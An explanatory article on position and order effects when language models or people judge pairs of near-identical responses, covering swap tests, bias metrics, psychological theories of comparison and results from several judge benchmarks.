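# Order effects and pairwise comparison in evaluating similar model responses and prompts

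## What is judged, and where order enters

People who build or compare AI language models need to know which responses are better, and for open-ended work they have a person or another language model judge them. An order effect is any change in a judgement caused by the order of the items. Lech Mazur (2026) gives a clear example from his benchmark of near-identical stories. He showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 two versions of the "midnight bakery" story that differ in a line or two and asked which was better, then asked again with the versions swapped. The model answered "1" both times, meaning the version that came first, so it chose a different version each time.

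Mazur's procedure is a swap test, in which the same judge sees the same pair in both orders. If the judge picks a different underlying item after the swap, as GPT-5.4 did, the result is an order flip. A flip may come from position bias, a tendency to favour an item because of its position, but one flip on one pair is weak evidence of this. A judge that chose at random would pick the same position twice, and so flip, on about half of all pairs. Telling random choice from position bias takes many pairs and a measure called the first-shown rate, which is the share of decisive verdicts (excluding ties) that go to the item shown first. This rate settles near 50% for a judge that chooses at random and is 100% for one that always picks the first item.

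### Why models judge models

Some outputs need no judge. If a model writes a program, the evaluator can run it against tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. They work poorly when many different answers are acceptable, since a string match can't tell a good short story from a dull one. Anthropic treats human graders as the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive, and some tasks need experts who are hard to find in large numbers. A model judge can read free-form text at scale, but it is somewhat inconsistent between runs and has to be calibrated against people. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) notes that model judges have become common across language tasks because they save on human annotation.

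The case for trusting model judges rests largely on how often they agree with people. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites the study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. In that study, strong model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time. But such an average can include many pairs with an obvious winner, so it is weak evidence about close pairs. Developers also train models on judges' verdicts, so a judge's bias can pass into the next model as well as into a ranking.

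### What the judge receives and returns

In pairwise comparison the judge sees two items and says which is better. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used a typical prompt: instructions, the user's question, then "Response A" and "Response B", with a request to output A, B, or C for a tie. In symbols, a prompt x and two responses go in and one of three verdicts comes out:

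R(x, y_a, y_b) → {y_a, y_b, tie}

Their prompt also told the judge to avoid position bias, but they still ran every pair in both orders and combined the results. They left GPT models out of one comparison, partly because those models' position bias was so strong.

In absolute grading, which papers also call pointwise scoring, the judge scores one item at a time on a fixed scale. Tripathi and colleagues used 1 to 7:

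R(x, y) → s, where s is one of 1, 2, …, 7

A prompt for scoring a single response usually has more parts than a pairwise one. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a layout adapted from earlier work. The judge reads a task description, sometimes a reference answer that deserves full marks, a rubric defining each score from 1 to 5, the user's instruction, and the response. It then writes feedback, followed by an integer score. The evaluator makes any comparison afterwards, from the scores of two responses.

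When the judge is a model, the evaluator can often see the probability it assigned to each possible answer, not only the answer it printed. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the scores using those probabilities as weights, so a judge that puts 60% on a 5 and 40% on a 6 yields 5.4. This matters for similar items because two responses that both receive a printed "5" may have different weighted scores.

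### Two responses, or two prompts

In the bakery case, the judge compares two similar responses to one prompt. The evaluator wants to know which is better, and a tie means the judge found neither better.

In a different task, the evaluator gives the same model paired prompts, which differ in only one feature, to see whether it treats them alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes such a test with 1,350 pairs across 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of work, such as a persuasive essay, from two opposed political positions. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judges the two responses together. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical account of the method, the grader can answer that A is better, that B is better, or that the two are similarly helpful, and a pair counts as even-handed when the grader's probability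 for the last option exceeds 0.5. For refusals and hedging, the evaluation uses absolute grading, in which the grader scores each response individually.

With paired prompts, the prompts are nearly identical, but one response argues for a policy and the other against it. The judge has to compare how well each response makes its case, regardless of its position, and the developer hopes the judge will find no difference. An order effect therefore distorts this task differently from a comparison of two systems. When an evaluator compares two systems and always places the same one first, a judge that favors the first response inflates that system's win rate. With paired prompts, the same preference makes equally good responses look unequal, and if one political side always came first, the result would look like political bias in the model under test.

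High agreement between judges does not rule out order bias, because two judges that both favor the first position will often agree. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% in a similar evaluation with human graders.

### Four points of entry

Order can affect an evaluation through the positions of the two items in a pair, the sequence in which a judge grades items, the order of score options or criteria in the judge's instructions, and the order in which the evaluated model receives the prompts.

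Researchers have studied the positions of the candidates in the prompt the most. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, studied 15 model judges over more than 150,000 evaluations, some with two candidates and some with longer lists.

Order matters because evaluators often put many items into one prompt to save money. A language model writes from left to right, and each word can depend on everything before it. As Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Judged in Company*, a model writing its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items has already read the other 24 and written eleven verdicts. In one of their examples, the model Qwen3-4B graded a student's answer to a biology question as correct when the answer stood alone. It graded the same answer as partially correct in two random batches of 25 and as correct in another, each time with high confidence. The batches differed in the other answers,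 their order and the position of this answer, so the example alone doesn't show which difference changed the grade.

An earlier item can shift the judgement of a later one away from itself (a contrast effect), so that a decent answer looks worse after a brilliant one, or toward itself (assimilation). In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled sequences. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, which is consistent with a contrast effect. Some of that gap could arise because removing a weak proposal from a pool of 30 leaves the remaining 29 slightly stronger on average, which alone could produce a difference of up to about 3.4 points. But when Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that accounts for each proposal's quality,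 the negative effect of a preceding acceptance remained for this judge and two others.

Anchoring, the pull of a number or score that the judge has already seen, can occur even when the judge has seen no other item. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test in which the judge grades a single answer from 0 to 5. The prompt includes a score attributed to an earlier judge, and the judge does not know that this score is random.

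Order can affect absolute grading even when each response is graded alone in a fresh prompt, because the rubric is itself a list. Xu and colleagues treated the rubric as a multiple-choice question and applied counterbalancing, in which each item appears equally often in each position. For a five-point rubric they used ten orderings, so each score appeared exactly twice in each position. A judge that chose scores only by their meaning would then pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B chose every position close to 20% of the time. Because the bias differs between models, an evaluator can't correct for it by assuming that judges always favor the first option.

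The order of criteria also affects scores. When Xu and colleagues asked for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, a criterion's place in the list shifted its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. This effect is separate from the order of responses in a pair.

The order of prompts may also affect the evaluated model's responses. If an evaluator puts both halves of a prompt pair into one conversation, the model writes its second response with the first in its context. It may then repeat or balance what it wrote before, creating a similarity or difference that separate conversations would not have produced. Anthropic's political test avoided this by using single prompts with single responses, but it did not examine longer conversations. There is less direct evidence of this effect for evaluated models than for judges. Xie and Alanwar cite a finding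 that model judges' assessments drift with the tone of earlier turns, and a model under test reads its earlier turns in the same way.

### Order, chance and content

Verdicts also change by chance. Models usually pick each word with some randomness, so both the response under test and the judge's verdict on it may differ from run to run. An evaluator who swaps two items and sees a new verdict needs to know how often the verdict would have changed without the swap. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) includes this kind of control in a related test. It reverses the direction of a scoring scale and compares the resulting disagreement with the disagreement between repeated judgements under an unchanged prompt.

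Repeating the same prompt is a weak control when the judge's randomness is turned off, because the judge then returns nearly the same answer every time. Making a harmless edit to the prompt is a stricter test. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 23.6% of its scores on one benchmark when they listed the rubric from 5 down to 1, and 16.5% when they kept the order but wrote the scores as Roman numerals. Much of the 23.6% may therefore reflect sensitivity to any edit. Xie and Alanwar made this comparison systematically. For their five main models, moving items to new random batches changed 11–22% of decisions on harmful comments and student answers, which was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction did.

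Averaging over repeated runs in the same order removes random variation but not the order effect. Xu and colleagues compared ten readings in one fixed order with ten readings in balanced orders. The fixed-order readings produced only 8% of the improvement in agreement with human scores that the balanced orders produced.

Content biases, unlike position bias, stay with an item when the order changes. Many judges favor longer responses, and Tripathi and colleagues studied other content biases by rewriting responses to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering while holding constant how well they followed the instructions. If one bakery story were longer and the judge rewarded length, the judge would pick that story in both orders and pass the swap test. Consistency after a swap is therefore evidence against position bias, but not evidence that the judge is responding to quality.

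Near-identical items are the hard case because the quality gap between them is small. This gap is how much better one item is than the other by the judge's own standard, apart from order. Xu and colleagues report Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the gap significantly influences position bias, while a difference in length does not. Li and Ding's model of a judge shows why one would expect the gap to matter. They write the chance of accepting an item as σ(θ + C), where θ is the item's quality, C is a shift due to context, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With a shift of −0.3, an excellent item with θ = 4 drops from a 98.2% chance of acceptance to 97.6%, while a borderline item with θ = 0 drops from 50% to 43%.

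The same applies to a pair if θ is the quality gap and C is the bias toward the first slot. Two versions of a story that differ in a line or two have a gap close to zero, so even a small C can decide the verdict. Xie and Alanwar's results on a task that was easy for their models are consistent with this. On star ratings for reviews, a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions.

For a single pair the flip may be harmless, since either story can reasonably win if the two bakery stories really are equally good. But when an evaluator adds up hundreds of such verdicts, a preference for one slot accumulates in favour of whichever system the evaluator put there, whereas random choices would tend to cancel out.

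## How people compare two similar things

Human judges also favor items in certain positions, and psychologists have studied this since 1860, when Gustav Fechner described the time-order error. When a person judges which of two successive tones is louder, the order can affect the answer even when the tones are equally loud. The error is positive when people overestimate the first item and negative when they overestimate the second. For items shown side by side, Fechner used the term space-order error, which is positive when people overestimate the left one.

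In many experiments, the favored slot changes with the items. *Beware how you compare* (Englund and Hellström, 2013) describes a study in which listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant musical excerpts but the first of two unpleasant ones. In another, people overestimated the left of two short lines and the right of two long ones. The simplest explanation, a fixed bonus for one slot like the constant C in the formula at the end of the last section, can't account for these reversals because it always favors the same slot.

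### Why equal items can feel unequal

Åke Hellström's sensation-weighting model, which dates from 1979, replaces the constant with two weights. It assumes that people don't compare two items directly. They blend each item with a reference level, which is their sense of what is neutral or normal given what they have met so far, and then compare the two blends:

d = k{[s₁ψ₁ + (1 − s₁)ψ_ref] − [s₂ψ₂ + (1 − s₂)ψ_ref]} + b

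- d is the difference the person feels. A positive d favors the first item and a negative d favors the second.
- ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the subjective magnitudes of the first and second items, such as how loud or how good each one seems.
- ψ_ref is the reference level on the same scale.
- s₁ and s₂ are the weights. At a weight of 1 the item counts in full, and at 0 the person responds as if the item were merely average.
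- k sets the scale of the answers, and b is a leftover bias that has nothing to do with the weighting.

If the two items are equally good and b is zero, this reduces to d = k(s₁ − s₂)(ψ − ψ_ref). The order effect then depends on which weight is larger and on whether the items are above or below the reference level.

Suppose a reader scores responses out of 10, with a reference level of 5, k = 1 and b = 0. The first response has a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.8. Two responses that both deserve a 7 become 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2 and 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, so the second feels better by 0.4. With the same weights, two responses that both deserve a 3 become 3.8 and 3.4, so the first feels better by 0.4.

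When the quality gap is small, the unequal weights can reverse the reader's preference. If the first response deserves 7.3 and the second 7.0, the blends are 6.38 and 6.6, and the reader prefers the worse response by 0.22. With the order swapped, the reader prefers the better response by 0.64. Either order alone could mislead, but averaging the two results gives 0.21 in favor of the better response, which is the true gap of 0.3 multiplied by the average weight of 0.7.

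When items come one after the other, the first often gets the smaller weight. According to Atlas of Science's *Our sense of length difference between two successive time intervals depends on*, researchers see this as a sensible adaptation, because people have less information about the first item by the time they compare the two. It is reasonable to pull a faded impression toward the average. Hellström found that when people chose between color patterns or jingles presented in succession, they gave the second more weight and, on average, favored it. He suggested that most of the patterns and jingles were above the reference level, which was low because it partly reflected the plain visual or silent background.

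### Checking one item's features against the other's

Feature matching explains the asymmetry differently. It grew out of Amos Tversky's 1977 work on similarity, and Houston, Sherman and Baker applied it to preferences in 1989. In this account, people compare in a direction, judging one item (the subject) against the other (the referent). When two items arrive in sequence, researchers usually assume that the second is the subject, because the first is already in mind when the second appears.

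Take two responses to a user who wants to descale a kettle. Both give the same four correct steps in nearly the same words. Response A adds that lemon juice works if there is no vinegar, and Response B adds how often to repeat the job. Assume that the two additions are equally useful. A judge who reads A and then B would go through these steps:

1. The judge treats B as the subject and looks for each of its features in A.
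2. The four shared steps cancel, since they give no reason to prefer either response.
3. B's advice on how often to descale has no match in A, so it counts in B's favor.
4. The judge never runs the same check from A's side, so the lemon juice tip gets less attention.

If the unique feature of the subject (B) has a weight of 1 and that of the referent (A) has a weight of 0.6, B wins by 1 to 0.6. If the additions are replaced with equally minor flaws, such as a misspelling of "vinegar" in A and a repeated sentence in B, B's flaw counts −1 and A's counts −0.6, so A wins. Showing B first would reverse both verdicts.

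The judge in this example therefore favors the second response when the two differ in their merits and the first when they differ in their flaws. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, it would pick the first response 50% of the time, the same rate as a judge choosing at random, even though every choice depended on the order.

Sensation weighting and feature matching often give the same prediction, and Englund and Hellström prefer the weighting model because it is simpler. But their predictions can differ when two responses are nearly identical. Many pairs from strong models probably consist of two excellent responses, each with one small flaw. In such a pair, giving the second response more weight favors it, because both responses are well above the reference level. Feature matching favors the first response, because the strengths cancel out and the second response's flaw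 gets the most attention.

### Experiments on the direction of comparison

Survey researchers can set the direction of a comparison by how they word a question. "Is tennis more exciting than soccer or less exciting?" makes tennis the subject. In *Asking comparative questions*, Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann (1995) ran four studies with 118 college students and 617 other adults and found that the direction strongly affected the answers. In some cases, reversing the direction changed which of the two things people ranked higher.

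This leaves open whether the wording matters or just which item people read first. Englund and Hellström designed two experiments to separate these explanations. In an earlier study, they had printed two items on opposite sides of a page, with statements such as "I like more than" between them. People tended to prefer the left item when both were attractive (apple and pear) and the right item when both were unattractive (headache and stomach ache). This pattern could have come from the left-to-right layout or from the sentence, whose subject was the left item.

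For the first experiment they kept the layout but removed the sentence, and 168 psychology students compared 24 pairs by marking arrows that pointed to the preferred item. The effect disappeared, as the left and right items had almost identical weights (0.756 and 0.761) and the attractiveness of a pair didn't predict any order effect. For the second experiment, with 174 students, they put one item above the other and brought the sentence back. The upper item, now the subject, had a weight of about 0.72 and the lower one about 0.65. People again leaned toward the subject when both items were attractive and toward the referent when both were unattractive.

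The second result is statistically clear but small. Students rated how much they liked each item from −3 to 3. Because the weights differ by 0.07, the expected preference changes by about 0.14 when both items are rated 2 instead of 0. Neighboring answers on the preference scale are 1 apart, so a change of that size matters only when people are close to indifferent.

In *Direction of Comparison in Typicality Judgments*, Sara Hodges and Tom Hollenstein also found the reversal in judgements of how typical someone is of a group. They had 82 students compare two movie stars and 153 compare two fraternity members. People who considered each one alone had rated the two in each pair as equally typical. When the two shared typical features but had unusual unique features, participants rated the second as less typical than the first. When the unique features were typical, they rated the second as more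 typical. So two items can get equal scores when rated separately, and people can still consistently prefer one when comparing them.

Some evidence also suggests that people find it natural to take the earlier item as the standard. In *The Sequence of Standard and Target in Pairwise Magnitude Comparisons*, Striewe (2021) ran eleven experiments in which 1,018 participants compared simple items such as digits or shapes. In eight of them, people were faster and more accurate when the standard came before the item they had to judge. The experiments measured performance on questions with right answers, so they support the assumption about direction but don't show that direction changes preferences.

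*Order effects in sequentially judged options due to the direction of comparison* (Bruine de Bruin and Keren, 2003) extends the argument from pairs to sequences in which people compare each new option with earlier ones. Wändi Bruine de Bruin explained the idea in BioEd Online's *Compete last finish first*, saying that a judge watching a skater wonders, "did the last one have this neat new thing?" If the competitors are all good, their unique features are mostly merits, so each new competitor has an advantage. According to Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First*, her earlier research found the same preference for later options when people chose an apartment or a possible partner.

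### How secure is feature matching?

The direction effect has held up better than the rest of the theory. In *Choosing the Hard Way*, Chang (2024) asked 435 students to rate two restaurants of similar quality. The direction effect replicated but the cancellation effect did not, so it is doubtful that people ignore whatever two items share. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to reproduce Tversky's original finding that people may rate A as more similar to B than B is to A. They found an asymmetry in some other measures, but not in the similarity ratings.

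Englund and Hellström raise the more basic problem that a researcher usually can't observe which item a person took as the subject. A researcher could easily infer from the second item's win that it was the subject and then count the win as support for the theory, which would be circular. Englund and Hellström suggest estimating the two weights from the data and treating the item with the larger weight as the subject. That is better than assuming a direction, but it still needs an independent check that the item with the larger weight is the subject.

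People who read two items in sequence may not compare them feature by feature. In *Choosing among options presented sequentially versus simultaneously*, a review of research on choice, Basu and Savani (2018) conclude that seeing options together encourages people to focus on the differences, while seeing them one at a time encourages people to process each option as a whole. Two responses on one screen fall between these cases, since a person reads them in order but can look back.

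If the direction effect comes from uneven attention, making people attend to both items should weaken it. Hodges, in *Reasons for the Referent*, tested this in two studies, one on student government candidates and one on college courses. The two options shared good features and had unique bad ones, or shared bad features and had unique good ones. Some participants listed reasons for how they felt about the options before rating them, which reduced the direction effect but did not eliminate it. Judging by their lists, this may be because they formed more global evaluations and considered the unique features of both options, instead of concentrating on those of the second, as people usually do.

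### When the first item wins and when the last one does

People show an order effect even when two items are identical and feature matching has no unique features to compare. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, told 142 people that they would taste different wines of one grape variety, but poured every sample from the same wine. Each person tasted two, three, four or five samples and then chose a favorite. With two samples, about 70% chose the first. In every longer sequence, people also chose the first sample more often than the second or third (a primacy effect). In sequences of four or five, the last sample also had an advantage (a recency effect), but only among people who knew a lot about wine.

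Mantonakis and colleagues explain both effects by proposing that tasters start with the first wine as their favorite and compare each new wine with the current favorite. Suppose each new wine has a 30% chance of replacing the favorite. With two wines, the first wins 70% of the time. With five, the first wins only 24% of the time because it has to remain the favorite through four comparisons (0.7⁴), while the fifth has to win only one and does so 30% of the time. The second, third and fourth wines win about 10%, 15% and 21% of the time. The same tendency to keep the current favorite therefore gives a strong advantage to the first item in a pair and an advantage to both the first and last items in a longer list.

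Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, turned this account into a formula and simulated it:

p(new) = (1 − π) × Q_new / (Q_new + Q_old)

Q_new and Q_old are the quality of the new item and the current favorite, and π is inertia, the chance that the person keeps the favorite regardless of quality. Two equally good wines with π = 0.4 give the 30% figure. In the simulations, the first item had no advantage when inertia was zero. On this account, primacy comes from a reluctance to switch.

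For a pair, the formula implies that order changes an item's chance of winning by the same amount whatever the quality gap, which an evaluator could test. With π = 0.4, an item of quality 6 beats an item of quality 5 about 73% of the time when it comes first and 33% when it comes second. For an item of quality 9 against one of quality 1, the figures are 94% and 54%. The difference is 40 percentage points in both cases because inertia does not depend on quality. The effect of a fixed shift inside a logistic function, as in the last section, would shrink as the quality gap grew. Few people would choose a terrible response over an excellent one nearly half the time just because it came first, so constant inertia is probably a fair description only when the items are hard to tell apart.

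Contests provide most of the evidence for recency. In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) found that later performers received higher ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest and in World and European figure skating championships. In Eurovision this happened whether judges scored after each act or at the end, which counts against the idea that judges simply remember the last acts best. But performers, unlike identical wines, differ from one another, and as Discover notes, they may perform better when they follow others.

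These results fit together fairly well. The first item tends to win when there are few items and people can't find a reason to switch, while later items tend to win in long sequences or when each has some visible merit that the earlier ones lacked. The effect of expertise is less clear. Canic and Pachur suggest that experts have less inertia, which should weaken primacy, but in the wine study the knowledgeable tasters showed a larger primacy effect than the others in sequences of two and three. The knowledge groups were small, though, with as few as 13 people tasting a given number of wines. In *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025) found that the expert judges on *The Great British Bake Off* favored the first dish in blind tastings.

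### What carries over to language models

This work is fairly direct evidence about human graders of AI responses. It gives good reason to expect some order effect on close pairs and to avoid questions like "Is Response B better than Response A?", which make one response the subject. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because the participants judged wines, restaurants and lists of traits rather than two long answers to the same question.

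People may give the first item less weight because their memory of it fades, but this has no obvious counterpart in a language model that still has the full text of both responses in its prompt. A model also has no palate to tire. Because it works from left to right, however, it can use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse. A model could therefore check the second response against the first, as feature matching describes, though this isn't evidence that any model does so. A model could also have learned a preference for one position from its training data without comparing features.

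The human findings are therefore more useful for suggesting tests than for making predictions. An evaluator can calculate the first-shown rate separately for pairs that differ by a merit and pairs that differ by a flaw, and then for good pairs and bad pairs. If the rate is below 50% for merits and above 50% for flaws, something like feature matching is plausible. If it varies with the overall quality of the pair, the weighting formula may describe the judge better. If it stays on one side of 50% throughout, a simple preference for one slot is enough to explain it. GPT-5.4's two answers of "1" in the bakery test are compatible with all three explanations.

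## Swapping the order of two near-identical responses

For a swap test, the evaluator uses a fresh prompt for each order and changes nothing else. If the judge can declare a tie, each pair falls into one of six groups. The letters stand for the number of pairs in each.

| Verdicts in the two orders | What the judge preferred | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First once, second once | The same response both times | S |
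| First both times | Whichever response came first | F |
| Second both times | Whichever response came second | L |
| Tie both times | Neither response | T |
| Tie once, first once | One response, but only when it came first | H₁ |
| Tie once, second once | One response, but only when it came second | H₂ |

GPT-5.4's flip on the bakery pair belongs in F. Running every pair twice doubles the number of model calls, so *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activations while judging a pair in one order can predict a flip.

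### What evaluators calculate from the verdicts

With N pairs in total, the main measures are:

- Share of decisive pairs = (S + F + L) / N. In these pairs the judge chose a winner in both orders.
- Order flip rate = (F + L) / (S + F + L). This is the share of decisive pairs in which the winner changed.
- First-shown rate = (S + 2F + H₁) / (2S + 2F + 2L + H₁ + H₂). It counts verdicts instead of pairs, and each pair in S adds one verdict for each slot.
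- Position consistency = (S + T) / N.
- Preference fairness = (L + H₂ − F − H₁) / N. It runs from −1, when every pair goes to the first slot, to 1, when every pair goes to the second.
- Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer when the order stays the same, averaged over prompts.
- The rating bonus for being shown first is a response's score in the first slot minus its score in the second, averaged over responses.

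Shi and colleagues introduced preference fairness, which is a rescaled difference between the number of changes that favor the second slot (b) and the number that favor the first (a). Their formula multiplies each count by its share of all changes and subtracts the first-slot product from the second-slot product before rescaling, but b²/(a + b) − a²/(a + b) simplifies to b − a.

The flip rate leaves out any pair with a tie in either order, while position consistency counts a tie in both orders as consistent and a tie in only one as inconsistent. A judge that calls many ties can therefore have both a low flip rate and low position consistency.

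Repetition stability should also be interpreted carefully, because its lowest realistic value is well above zero. If a judge chooses at random between two responses three times, all three choices match a quarter of the time, and two of the three match otherwise. Its average stability is therefore 0.75.

The rating bonus can reveal a position effect even when the verdict doesn't change. Suppose a judge scores each bakery story 6 when it comes first and 5 when it comes second. The bonus is 1 point, both stories average 5.5, and the verdict flips when the order is swapped. If one story were two points better, the judge would prefer it in both orders despite the same bonus.

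### Balanced verdicts can still be unstable

When there are no ties, the first-shown rate simplifies to

first-shown rate = 1/2 + (F − L) / 2N

Flips toward the first slot raise the first-shown rate and flips toward the second slot lower it, so they can cancel out. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders, and each picks the same winner in both orders for 60 pairs, giving both a flip rate of 40%. If all 40 of the first judge's flips favor the first slot, its first-shown rate is 70%. If the second judge's flips split 20 to 20, its first-shown rate is 50%.

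An even split can come from a judge that favors different slots on different pairs, as in the feature-matching example. Shi and colleagues' results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MT-Bench look more like this than like random choice. The model gave the same answer whenever they repeated a prompt (a stability of 1.00 after rounding), but its verdict changed on 33% of pairs when they swapped the responses. Its preference fairness was only 0.07, so about 20% of all pairs shifted toward the second slot and 13% toward the first. An evaluator who checked only the balance between slots would have seen little sign of this inconsistency.

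An evaluator can compare F with L to check whether the flips favor one slot. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to software for running swap tests, describes an exact test for this. If a judge has no overall preference for a slot, each flip is like a coin toss. Out of 20 flips, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time.

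### From ChatGPT to fifteen judges

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported an early result that made the problem widely known. ChatGPT compared its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The prompt told ChatGPT not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement, but changing the order could make Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions. According to the 2023 preprint, Vicuna won 82.5% of the questions when its answer came second and 2.5% when it came first.

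GPT-4 had the opposite bias in the same comparison, favoring the first response. Vicuna won 51.3% of the time when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of questions, but on only 5.0% when Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with those of Alpaca-13B, a weaker model. As a judge, ChatGPT still changed its verdict on 52.5% of the Vicuna and Alpaca pairs, despite the larger quality gap.

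Shi and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with 15 judges and two benchmarks. On MT-Bench they compared 30 models' answers with Vicuna-13B's. On DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks, they compared ten models' work with a human's. They also repeated some prompts three times in the same order to see how much of the inconsistency was chance.

Their stability figures give a rough estimate of how often two runs in the same order disagree. If a judge gives one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, three runs split two to one with probability 3p(1 − p). Each split lowers the stability score by a third, so the expected stability is 1 − p(1 − p). Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the difference between 1 and the expected stability. The table applies this to six of the judges on MT-Bench.

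| Judge | Repetition stability | Disagreement expected from chance | Verdict changed after a swap | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 18% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0% | 24% | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.00 | 0% | 33% | 0.07 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 20% | 24% | −0.04 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation, and their results support this for the first five judges. For o1-mini, chance could account for most of the changes. These estimates are approximate because the repeated prompts covered only a sample of the questions and models.

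The favored slot also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference on MT-Bench but favored the second slot on DevBench, with a preference fairness of 0.22. GPT-4's score went from 0.02 on MT-Bench to −0.13 on DevBench, where it favored the first slot. Claude 3 Haiku had the most extreme bias of the 15 judges, favoring the second slot in about three quarters of all DevBench pairs. So an evaluator can't measure a judge's bias on one benchmark and use it to correct the results on another.

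### Quality gap and length

Shi and colleagues found that, for every judge, position consistency was higher when the quality gap between the responses was larger. In a regression, the lengths of the question, the answer and the whole prompt barely improved the prediction of position bias.

However, part of the link between consistency and the quality gap comes from how the gap is calculated. Shi and colleagues calculate a model's overall win rate from the same verdicts, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win, and define the gap as how far that rate is from 50%. If a model wins 70 of 100 pairs in both orders, loses 10 in both and has 20 inconsistent ones, its win rate is 80% and the gap is 30 points. A gap of 40 points requires at least 80 of the 100 pairs to be consistent.

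A small gap does not by itself cause low consistency. A judge could pick each side in half of the pairs and keep every verdict when the order is swapped, which would give a gap of zero and perfect consistency. The judges were least consistent when the gap was small, so this half of the pattern is evidence that the gap matters. Wang and colleagues found something similar for individual pairs. Order strongly affected GPT-4's results when the two responses' scores were within a point of each other, and the results were fairly stable when the scores differed by three or more. It is reasonable to conclude that the gap matters more than length, but Shi and colleagues' curves probably exaggerate how much more.

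Most of the pairs were also fairly easy. On more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, at least 80% of the judges agreed, so the averages are weak evidence about close pairs.

### 193 pairs of nearly identical stories

Lech Mazur's benchmark consists almost entirely of close pairs. For each of 193 pairs, two editor models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, made the same small change to the same base story. The judge sees the two edited stories but not the request behind them. It rates each story from 1 to 7, then answers "1", "2", that they tie, or that it doesn't have enough information.

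Mazur published the first edition on 21 April 2026. *Ingest* (2026), a set of third-party notes on its data files, gives the results for 27 judge models. The average first-shown rate was 63.3%, and the median model flipped on 44.8% of its decisive pairs. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning was the worst, at 66.3%. The judges' overall flip rate for the midnight bakery pair was 87.5%.

A later edition covers 36 models, with a mean first-shown rate of 64.3% and a median flip rate of 41.3%. The small fall in the flip rate doesn't show that models are improving, because the set of models changed. A single judge with both of these rates and no ties would flip toward the first slot on about 35% of pairs and toward the second on about 6%.

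Models varied widely around the average. Mistral Large 3 favored the second slot. In the first edition, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were the only models that rarely flipped and still chose a winner in most pairs.

GPT-5.4's result is the hardest to attribute to chance. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains why with a simple model. A judge that prefers one response and picks it with probability p in either order will flip, or choose a different response after the swap, with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignores content and picks the first slot with probability q flips with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than 50%. If GPT-5.4 chose a winner in nearly all 193 pairs, random choice would produce a flip rate between about 43% and 57% in 19 cases out of 20, and its actual rate of 66.3% is well outside that range. GPT-5.4 also wrote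 one story in every pair, but a preference for its own writing would have made it flip less.

A flip rate below 50% is harder to interpret because either noise or a mild position bias can produce it. *Who Judges Matters* notes this ambiguity for its Llama and Qwen judges, but its Gemma judge seemed to favor the response shown first in about 88% of its choices.

### Ties, single runs and other limits

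A judge can avoid flips by calling ties. In the first edition, Xiaomi's MiMo flipped on 19.8% of its decisive pairs, compared with a median of 44.8%, but only 54.9% of its pairs were decisive, and 30% of its answers were ties.

About 87 of the 193 pairs had at least one tie, and there were about 116 ties in all, so MiMo must have called a tie in both orders for roughly 29 pairs and in only one order for roughly 58. Adding those 58 to its roughly 21 flips gives about 79 pairs, or 41%, in which the verdict depended on the order. All of them would count as inconsistent under Shi and colleagues' measure.

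The benchmark also seems to have only one run per order. The first edition contains 10,422 answers, which is exactly 27 models times 193 pairs times two orders. The flips therefore include an unknown amount of random variation.

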